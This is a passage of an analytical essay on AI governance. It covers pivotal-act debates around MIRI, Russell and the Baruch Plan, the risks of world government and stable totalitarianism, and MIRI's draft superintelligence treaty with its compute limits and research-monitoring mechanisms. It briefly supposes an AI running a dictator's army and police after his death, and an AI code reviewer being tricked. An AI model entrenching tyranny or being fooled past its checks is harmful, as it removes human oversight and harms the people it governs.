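Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but thought it unwise to shun people who discuss pivotal acts. He argued that if such an act turns out to be necessary, a group that has thought about it for years will do it better than one that improvises in a panic. He also distinguished between causing less harm oneself and making the world safer. When American regulators held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from faulty tests, but far more people were harmed by the lack of testing. A laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may likewise cause less harm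 itself while leaving the world in more danger. As a gentler example of a pivotal act, he suggested using AI to run very fast simulations of the best human thinkers, who could monitor the world's AGI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened.

Other readers objected that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without weighing them against the difficulty of getting the major governments to act together. One reader believed that a lone act was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for everyone's hostile reactions. Critch answered that nobody can judge the act apart from the years of planning that would have to precede it. Neither of them offered a calculation. A comment under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* said that people who favor a pivotal act are mostly just much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, rather than committing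 a fallacy.

Their pessimism should depend partly on how much time is available. In the comments on Nate Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Bensinger argued that most hopes for governance seem to need about fifty years of experience with human-level AGI, when the world might get only one to five. Another commenter called fifty years too gloomy. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and states signed one in 1972, while the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. These cases show that governments can sign treaties quickly, but they are weaker evidence that governments will comply. The Soviet Union went on to run a vast secret weapons program in violation of the 1972 ban.

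### A disagreement about facts

Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, itself an AGI developer, gave their personal views on each of Yudkowsky's points in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). The need for a pivotal act was among the claims they disputed most. They agreed that the period of acute risk has to end, but did not think a few people would end it with one sudden, unilateral action. A team member later explained that the disagreement was mainly epistemic, in that most of them thought such an act was unlikely to be needed, though they also shared some of Critch's worries about aiming for one.

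They agreed less about what could replace it. Some doubted that the whole world would cooperate to avoid AGI, but one thought cooperation between Western laboratories might be enough. The document includes four respondents' comments on weak pivotal acts, and three of the four agreed with Yudkowsky, with qualifications, that no such acts exist. One respondent objected that Yudkowsky imagines a tiny group saving the world from everyone else, when in fact a tiny group wants to build a dangerous AGI and most people would gladly support not building it.

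The definition doesn't require a pivotal act to be unilateral. One participant in a later discussion argued that an ordinary moratorium agreed between governments would be a pivotal act if it worked. Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. But the word "act" tends to make people think of a lone hero. A commenter on *pivotal acts means something specific* complained of this, adding that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes.

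### The day after

A pivotal act has one good defense against the charge of utopian coercion, which is that it need not impose any ideal. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued in 2022 that a small group may have to act because no competent worldwide body is doing so, but that it must not decide what the future will be like. He thought fixing today's values in place would be a tragedy, as it would have been if the Romans had fixed theirs. In his view, the group should end the emergency and then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. This differs from the plan of Popper's utopian engineer, who has a finished design for everyone to live in.

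The lack of a design does not limit the means, however. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He preferred a smaller risk, and accepted this one only because he thought everyone would otherwise die. The moral case therefore depends entirely on that forecast. An act that had a 49 percent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise removed the danger without any deaths, would meet his standard. If extinction is nearly certain without the act, the act cuts the risk by about half. If the risk without it is 10 percent, the act makes extinction almost five times as likely.

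The group would also have to be right about its own AI, and could not check this by experiment. It would judge both questions alone, probably in secret, under the pressure that Critch described.

A pivotal act would also require far more power than the phrase "one act" suggests. One of Critch's readers asked what the team was supposed to do after destroying the chips, since every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their factories. To prevent that, the team would need enough power to defeat every army, and would probably have to become the government or bring existing ones under its influence. A defender of pivotal acts conceded that destroying the chips would be enough only if something also stopped people from making new ones, though he thought AI-driven propaganda might avoid a war. Bensinger likewise wrote that a pivotal act has failed if it only delays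 disaster, and that it must begin an indefinite pause.

Bensinger expects that, without intervention, ordinary people will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AI on a home computer. If so, the enforcers might start by controlling a handful of laboratories, but they would eventually have to police everyone who owns a powerful enough machine, as in Bostrom's Panopticon. Their power would have no obvious end date, and no outsider would be strong enough to remove it. The objections about concentrated power and irreversibility therefore apply to a pivotal act more strongly than the objection about ideals does.

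Soares's answer is to trust the people involved. He thinks that anyone competent and sane enough to align an AGI would probably also want to give the power up, and he reports that the serious alignment researchers he knows take moral humility for granted. Hayek's argument about who rises in a coercive organization counts against this, as does Critch's remark that the laboratory would have to hire people who think like "villains". Soares's evidence concerns the researchers who were discussing the problem in 2022, and a company or an army might choose quite different people to carry out the act.

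### From pivotal acts to a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares now campaign for governments to stop the race by agreement. They published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder reported in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn* that Yudkowsky told The New York Times he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less was "a sad little consolation prize". MIRI's 2025 position statement, *The Problem*, also calls on governments to halt development.

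MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would still let states carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky calls a treaty "an invocation of force". But he distinguishes lawful force from unpredictable violence. Lawful force comes from a short list of known sources, and people can avoid it by obeying published rules. He writes that people would be right to be frightened if others added unlawful force to the lawful kind.

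He also argues that unlawful violence would not work. If someone ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips instead, and a ban only works if it holds everywhere. This does not refute the older idea, because a pivotal act by definition works everywhere. His point about predictability is more damaging, because a private laboratory that suddenly disabled all its rivals would be using unauthorized force that nobody could have avoided by following a known rule.

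The aim has changed less than the choice of who should pursue it. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the big developers would only buy time unless progress stopped across the whole Earth, and the treaty is meant to stop it everywhere. He has also become somewhat more hopeful about politics. He objected that a proposed American ban on new data centers would not protect anyone if it was purely national. After its sponsors added a provision on chip exports, he wrote that politicians are sometimes much more sensible than libertarian literature had led him to expect.

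## World government as protection and as danger

Yudkowsky began with a single project that stops everyone else and later turned to a treaty between governments. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell considered the same two options in the opposite order in an August 1945 newspaper article about the atomic bomb. The debate he joined produced a detailed plan for world control of a dangerous technology and an early statement of the fear that such control could be as bad as the weapon.

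### The atomic precedent

Russell was writing *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) when he learned that Nagasaki had been bombed. He believed that either war or civilization had to end. He thought ending war would require an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would take over the existing bombs and guard the world's uranium with its own armed forces, and after that Russell expected nothing worse than an occasional brief revolt. But he feared that this plan was "Utopian", because the United States and the Soviet Union would each insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other. A "less Utopian and less desirable" possibility was that the United States, while it alone had the bomb, could force every country except its close allies to disarm. If this took one or two wars, he expected them to be short.

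That October Russell went further, writing that if the Soviet Union had time to consider joining an American-led confederation and still refused, a war against it would be justifiable. Scholars have argued ever since about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994) distinguishes a plain call for war from Russell's position that the West should threaten the Soviets with war and fight if they refused international controls. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, likewise argues that Russell wanted to threaten war to prevent it. The distinction is real, but such a threat is credible only from someone willing to carry it out. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed inviting the Soviets and, if they declined, starting without them in the hope that they would join later.

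The American government's own proposal was narrower. On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch asked the UN Atomic Energy Commission to create an International Atomic Development Authority. According to the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium, and nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. It would license and inspect safer uses and otherwise interfere as little as possible with national economies. This division would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would be clear evidence of cheating.

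Baruch also wanted swift punishment that no great power could veto. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The State Department report on which he based his plan had avoided the subject of enforcement because its writers did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office.

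Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council ended the plan. The timetable was part of the trouble, since America would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. A fairer timetable probably would not have saved it. Stalin had launched a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later, Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for the Soviets, was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either.

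The Spectator (1947) reported in December that Russell still believed only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could stop countries from making atomic weapons in wartime, though inspection might stop them in peacetime. Eighty years later, the world has had neither that government nor the atomic war he expected without it. Opponents of world government can say he offered a false choice, and his defenders can say humanity has been lucky, but one run of history can't show who is right.

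Russell thought even disarmament imposed by America was clearly better than the destruction of civilized life. Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who had lived under the Nazis, considered a harder choice in his 1958 book on the atom bomb and the future of mankind. He argued that the bomb could end human life, but total rule could end any life worth living, and people fleeing one danger might run into the other. He regarded Stalin's Soviet Union, like Nazi Germany, as totalitarian, and *Human Dignity in Jaspers' Criticism of Totalitarianism* (Toyoizumi) connects this judgment with Hannah Arendt's influence. *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024) groups Jaspers with other thinkers who asked what the possible death of the whole species meant for human life. Jaspers did not accept that survival automatically outranks freedom. He had more a hope than a policy for escaping the dilemma, which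 was that treaties and shared institutions would limit sovereignty and individuals would change morally.

### One agency at the top

Bostrom later generalized the idea of a unified world in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that guaranteed security and otherwise stayed out of sight. A laboratory that carried out a pivotal act and then permanently suppressed all its rivals would be close to becoming one.

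A singleton of any form can solve coordination problems that independent states cannot. Bostrom's main example is the arms race, and his later case for global governance rests on the same point. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, because human societies have grown from bands to nation states to international organizations. He added that a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and mind control let it stop every challenger.

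In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that a world system of governance would considerably reduce the risk of human extinction. They define this as global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority people regard as legitimate, and greatly ease cooperation. It could be a voluntary union of sovereign states or a world state with a monopoly on force.

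Jebari and Adler expect much of the benefit of world government to come from preventing wars between great powers, since only such a war would be likely to set off enough nuclear weapons to cause an extinction-level nuclear winter. Rivalry short of war is also dangerous. The Soviet bioweapons program could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler think an AI arms race would encourage similar carelessness. A common authority could also make free riders contribute their share, and countries that trusted one another could spend less on their armed forces, which cost $2.4 trillion worldwide in 2023.

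These mechanisms are plausible, but Jebari and Adler say the size of the reduction is hard to predict and give no figure. They also treat a loose union and a world state as much the same, because either would lower the risk of extinction. The two arrangements differ greatly in the danger of tyranny, which the paper does not discuss. Daniel Deudney, a theorist they cite, objects to a centralized world state. He would put nuclear weapons under controls that work only when several separate authorities agree, so that no single center acquires all the power.

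Jebari and Adler also expect unification to take a few centuries, which would be too late if superintelligence arrives soon. Governments could hardly unify much faster without force, and Bostrom warned that forcing a singleton on powers able to resist would be dangerous. Their proposal also depends on the system lasting, since the old risks would return if it fell apart, but the economist Bryan Caplan sees permanence as the main danger.

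### Tyranny without neighbors

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan argued that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended because of military defeat or a change of leaders, not because they were unworkable. Hitler fell only because foreign armies defeated him. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Stalin and Mao died in power, and the systems they left behind changed because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them.

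In Caplan's view, those leaders lost faith largely because freer and richer countries existed alongside their own. News of the difference leaked in, and top officials were the most likely to see it for themselves. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it would stop learning from others, fall behind and eventually become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better society to look at and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. The result would be stable totalitarianism, total rule that lasts for centuries or longer because nothing inside or outside can remove it.

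Bostrom had pointed out in 2005 that a singleton would lack the same safeguards. Other states can invade a badly governed country, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers, but none of this would work against a bad singleton. He suggested that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. But if it turned bad, it could abolish that variety. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it.

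Caplan concedes that history offers few cases, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. He thought better surveillance would hardly prolong a tyranny, because terror already controlled the public and the real threat came from secret skeptics inside the ruling party. That view now looks dated, since AI that read every official's messages might find those skeptics. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a more drastic use of AI, in which a dictator puts it in charge of the army and the police and orders it to pursue the same goals after his death. If the AI obeyed, succession would no longer endanger the regime.

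Caplan thought fear of catastrophe could lead to tyranny. He argued that the risk rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger, and he worried that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the rationale for world government. But he granted that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. Much of his disagreement with advocates of global control is therefore about how likely doom is.

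### Putting numbers on it

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He also said how his answer would change under several conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
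| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, under extensive government regulation | 10% |

The risk in the third row is 250 times the risk in the second. The figures imply that Caplan gave the world at most about a 20 percent chance of becoming one country, because a higher chance would push his overall estimate above 5 percent. He presented all the figures as guesswork. On the blog Econlib (2008), he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

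80,000 Hours puts the chance of somebody establishing permanent rule at about 0.3 percent over roughly the next century. It gives a 25 percent chance that technology will make such rule possible, a 25 percent chance that somebody will then try it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed. Most of the gap between this estimate and Caplan's 5 percent comes from the time span, because his covers ten centuries. Spread evenly, his estimate is about 0.5 percent per century, and neither figure is precise enough for the remaining difference to mean much. 80,000 Hours says it is unsure how to weigh the benefits of strong international institutions against the danger of a tyrant capturing them.

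A simple inequality shows what that trade depends on. Suppose a system of control lowers the probability of extinction by *a*, raises the probability of permanent tyranny by *b*, and has other costs *c*, such as lost privacy and slower research. Let extinction count as a loss of 1 and permanent tyranny as a loss of *v*, and measure *c* on the same scale. The control then prevents an expected loss of *a* and causes one of *v·b* + *c*, so it is worth having only if

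*a* > *v·b* + *c*

Suppose *a* = 5 percentage points, *b* = 10 points and *c* = 0. The control is then worthwhile if 5 is greater than 10*v*, which means *v* must be below 0.5. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is 40 percent as bad as extinction should accept the control, and someone who thinks it is 60 percent as bad should refuse it, even if they agree on every probability. If *c* is 1 point instead of 0, the threshold for *v* falls to 0.4.

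People disagree about *v*. Under a tyranny people are at least alive, and their descendants may become free, which suggests a value below 1. An older version of the 80,000 Hours profile quotes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who distinguishes a dark age that leaves humanity's prospects intact from a catastrophe that closes off nearly all of them. By that standard, a thousand-year tyranny from which humanity fully recovered would have a low *v*, however terrible for the forty or so generations who lived under it. Jaspers believed that total rule destroys whatever makes life worth living, which puts *v* near 1. Caplan wondered whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. If so, *v* would be above 1.

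The size of the original danger matters just as much. Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six, and Jebari and Adler calculate that at this rate the risk over a thousand years would reach 84 percent. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a world government halved the risk in every century. The thousand-year risk would fall to about 58 percent, so *a* would be about 26 points. Based on Caplan's table, *b* would be about 25 points if unification causes the whole difference between the second and third rows. If it had no other drawbacks, world government would then just pass the test even at *v* = 1. If the original risk were 1 percent per century, halving it would remove only about 5 points over the same period, and world government would fail unless *v* were below roughly 0.2.

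A world government that became a tyranny might lose part of the protection that justified it. Caplan observed that totalitarian regimes are bad at foreseeing disasters because people are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan also thought such regimes were very good at achieving goals they could reach by brute force, and closing chip factories may be one of those goals.

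The value of *b* need not be positive either. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's order does, and some writers argue that uncontrolled AI would concentrate power anyway. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that he worried about what it might become later. Berlin would have objected to *v* itself, since he denied that any single scale ranks survival against liberty for everyone. Anyone who has to choose still gives *v* a value in practice, but reasonable people may choose different values, and a world government would impose one on all of them.

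### The United States and China

Any authority over AI that did not rely on conquest would need American and Chinese consent. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. China has been friendlier to global governance. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would coordinate rules and help poorer countries share in the technology, but he did not propose letting it inspect or close Chinese laboratories. Neither government was offering anything like Baruch's Authority, which would have owned the dangerous atomic plants and punished even a great power.

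## An international ban on superintelligence and the monitoring it needs

Researchers outside government have drafted something closer to Baruch's plan. The most detailed current proposal is probably the draft treaty that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, and the drafters cite arms-control precedents for nearly every one. The treaty would ban everyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely, which the drafters think might take decades. They admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign it today, so they also sketch a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and shared information. The draft includes numbers, so readers can work out how much governments would have to monitor.

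### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. They would appoint the head of a technical body that runs inspections and proposes detailed limits, and either country could veto that body's decisions. Other countries could sign the treaty, and some might later join the council, but non-members could only recommend changes. An amendment would bind all signatories as soon as the council members agreed on it.

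The drafters defend this arrangement on practical grounds. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The MIRI draft gives a veto to the two countries most able to build a superintelligence, whereas Baruch had wanted to abolish the great powers' veto over punishment. Even a surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to fill some of this gap. Each would check compliance independently and receive everything the technical body learned.

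The two vetoes divide power, as do the nuclear controls that Deudney favors, and they protect Washington and Beijing from each other. A country outside the council would have no such protection, and the two superpowers could rewrite the rules that bind it without its consent.

### What the draft would ban

The main limits are on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

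Developers had already passed the upper limit when the drafters chose it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. The drafters would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the amount of computation used in training.

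To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Owners would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a registered facility, though they would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The drafters calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

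Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would help show whether registered chips were training a new AI or only running an existing one. If inspectors couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Governments would start with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but an appendix allows about two years to find the smallest, and its timetable doesn't cover single chips.

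Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. That would be a large job, since *Our latest work*, a list of findings by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, reports that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. But a few facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, which would make the job more manageable.

Countries that broke the rules would normally face sanctions first. If those failed, any member state with credible evidence could use sabotage or military strikes, even against a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to keep its response proportionate and explain it publicly, and could not use it to take territory or change a regime. The council would review the attack afterward, but since it decides by consensus, it could hardly condemn the United States or China. Under the draft, members must also assume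 that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a government planning a strike would not have to prove intent.

Leaving the treaty would not free a country from the ban. The country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Even after it left, other countries could attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence.

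The treaty has no expiry date. The drafters suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they meet, and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. The drafters don't say how many years or how much agreement would be enough. Either council member could also block any relaxation of the restrictions. Popper allowed temporary measures for a concrete and realizable end, and preventing superintelligence is fairly concrete, but the draft has no definite test for when the measures should stop.

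### Why the drafters want to restrict research

Limiting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that would escape monitoring. Officials would permit some of this research under supervision and prohibit the rest. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue.

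The drafters rely on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Suppose governments want a chip limit that always catches the same AI. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a limit that starts at 16 chips must fall after *t* years to

*N* = 16 / *r*^*t*

With *r* = 3, the limit falls to about one H100 chip after two and a half years and a fifth of a chip after four. A fifth of an H100 is roughly as powerful as a top gaming graphics card, so by then the limit would cover some home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

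The ban's proponents want to restrict research so that superintelligence never becomes so easy to build that governments have to watch everybody, as in Bostrom's scenario. The drawback is that the ban would restrict what a much smaller group may study.

The threefold rate may be too low. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year. The table shows the size of an equally strict limit, in H100-equivalents, if nothing slows the research:

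| Years | Threefold yearly fall | Sixfold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

At the sixfold rate, the limit falls to one chip after about a year and a half. A forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests the rate is sixtyfold a year for developers copying abilities that others have already reached, which would shorten the time to eight months. One commenter gave several reasons to think the sixtyfold estimate is too high.

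Progress can also come in jumps. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for the same performance about sevenfold. Another advance of that size would, with little warning, require lowering the limit from 16 chips to about two to keep it equally strict.

The table shows how the limit must change to keep catching the same AI, not when home computers will become dangerous, because the drafters deliberately set their limits below the level they think dangerous. If a dangerous AI takes 100 times as much compute as the treaty allows, home computers would reach that level about four years after they reach the treaty's limit at the threefold rate, or about two and a half years after at the sixfold rate. Nobody knows how large the margin is, but without a treaty it is shrinking. By November 2026, a year after the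 draft appeared, a limit as strict as the original would have been about five chips at the threefold rate.

### Cost is not compute

In September 2026, Roodman and Bye reported for Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

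Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using a finished model to answer questions. The formula for the chip limit concerns training compute, which is the arithmetic a developer performs to create a model. Putting Roodman and Bye's figure of 13 into that formula would wrongly imply that the limit must fall to a single chip in 13 months.

That cost can fall for reasons that make a model no easier to train. Chips get cheaper, competitors undercut one another, and a company may sell at a loss to win customers. A developer may even use extra compute to train a small model so that it will be cheap to run. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down. Lower profit margins would not change how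 many chips a secret project needed. Estimates also vary, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in cost at five- to tenfold a year.

The computing power needed to run AI still matters to the treaty, because a model that took many chips to train may need only a few to run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced AI by a year or less. Their developers had trained them on far more chips. If somebody trained a dangerous model and released it, inspectors at the large data centers could not stop people from running it at home. This is one reason the drafters want to stop training early. They write that once an AI can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures.

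### How well a research ban would have to work

A ban on research would never stop all of it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that if governments made such research a crime, total research effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

Suppose the effort falls to 10 percent and progress slows in proportion. At the threefold rate, the limit would then take 25 years to reach one chip and 40 years to reach home computers. At 1 percent, it would take 250 years to reach one chip. The ban would gain a lot of time even if some research continued, but the protection might end before a halt of several decades did. Progress may not slow in proportion to effort, since a few gifted researchers might account for much of the progress.

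If the ban proved too easy to evade, officials could lower the chip limit. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could do so immediately, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The drafters already mention the possibility of lowering the limit to eight chips. They plainly don't want to monitor home computers, yet no article of the treaty sets a minimum for the limit. Adding one would make their moral objection legally binding, but it might force governments to choose between respecting the minimum and keeping the ban effective.

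Hayek's distinction between general rules and official discretion applies here too. A limit of 10^24 FLOP resembles his highway code, because a developer can calculate in advance whether a plan would break it. The research rules leave much more to officials, who would decide which work was likely to advance AI toward superintelligence and could revise the categories later. Scher acknowledges that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. A scientist might therefore not know whether a project was legal until an official ruled on it, and Scher thinks the penalties could include prison.

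### Chips, researchers and everyone else

At first, this system would be far more limited than Bostrom's Panopticon. The chip rules require inspectors to watch machines in data centers and factories. The rules directly affect few private buyers, although the draft also calls for governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent.

The research rules require governments to watch people. According to Scher, about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. That is under the registration limit, so governments could not tell from even a perfect register of large clusters whether scientists were obeying the research ban. Researchers testing ideas that work only at larger scales would need more chips and be easier to notice.

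The number of people governments would watch depends on how broadly they defined the group. The MIRI team estimates that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced AI development and that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the main AI hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number who matter.

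If the true number is 50,000, governments would be watching about one person in 160,000. If they included ten million people with basic technical knowledge, they would be watching one in 800. Governments could move from the smaller group to the larger without amending the treaty, because the draft has them track people in "areas adjacent to restricted research" and leaves officials to decide what counts as adjacent.

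### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check whether researchers are obeying a ban. Five of them would prevent or discourage violations without detecting any, and he says some of the 28 may prove undesirable on closer study. He groups them by target, such as secret projects or declared companies. The table arranges them instead by how far they intrude on people, beginning with the mildest:

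| What authorities would do | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Ask people to comply or come forward | Whistleblower channels; public orders from leaders; education for researchers; signed statements from several employees |
| Control or check organizations' plans, records and products | Recordkeeping; registration of research plans; review before publication; tests for unexplained gains in AI ability; monitoring of chip-design software; monitoring of chip factories; secrecy for algorithms and data; preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread |
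| Examine code and computing | AI review of code; review of training methods; review of training data; classification of chip activity; chips that run only approved models; scanning of what users ask an AI and what it answers |
| Watch researchers at work | Interviews; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; secured workplaces without personal devices |
| Investigate people covertly or by compulsion | Intelligence on known targets; intelligence searches for unknown ones; search warrants; lie detection; sting operations |

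Whistleblower programs require no surveillance, since they depend on people choosing to report what they know. Scher cites the US financial regulator's program as a model. It gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Sworn statements from five or more employees that their company is obeying the rules would also be cheap, but he expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary.

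Reviewing papers before publication is more restrictive, even though nobody has to be followed or searched. Computer scientists often share their code publicly while still working on it, and those in high-risk fields would have to stop. An AI that reviewed a company's code could be less intrusive than a human inspector, because it might report only suspected violations and keep everything else confidential. The inspectors would have to be sure that it had been given all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

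The workplace monitoring measures extend practices already used in other industries. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, and many employers install monitoring software on work computers. Letting an international authority oversee such software on scientists' devices would be new. If monitoring did not satisfy governments, they could require high-risk researchers to work in secured rooms without their phones.

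Intelligence agencies might also intercept communications, examine financial records and question people close to a researcher, so they could end up watching more people than there are researchers. Undercover officers might offer scientists jobs in fake secret projects to see who accepted. Scher also includes lie detectors, though he concedes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation. But if the test wrongly flagged one in ten law-abiding researchers, it would cast suspicion on about 5,000 out of 50,000, which is a smaller version of the problem with Bostrom's innocent suspects.

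Scher thinks the most effective means of finding secret projects would probably be whistleblowers, which are among the least intrusive methods on his list, and intelligence agencies, which are among the most intrusive. For companies that have declared themselves, he prefers automatic checks of code and AI use, with human review only when needed.

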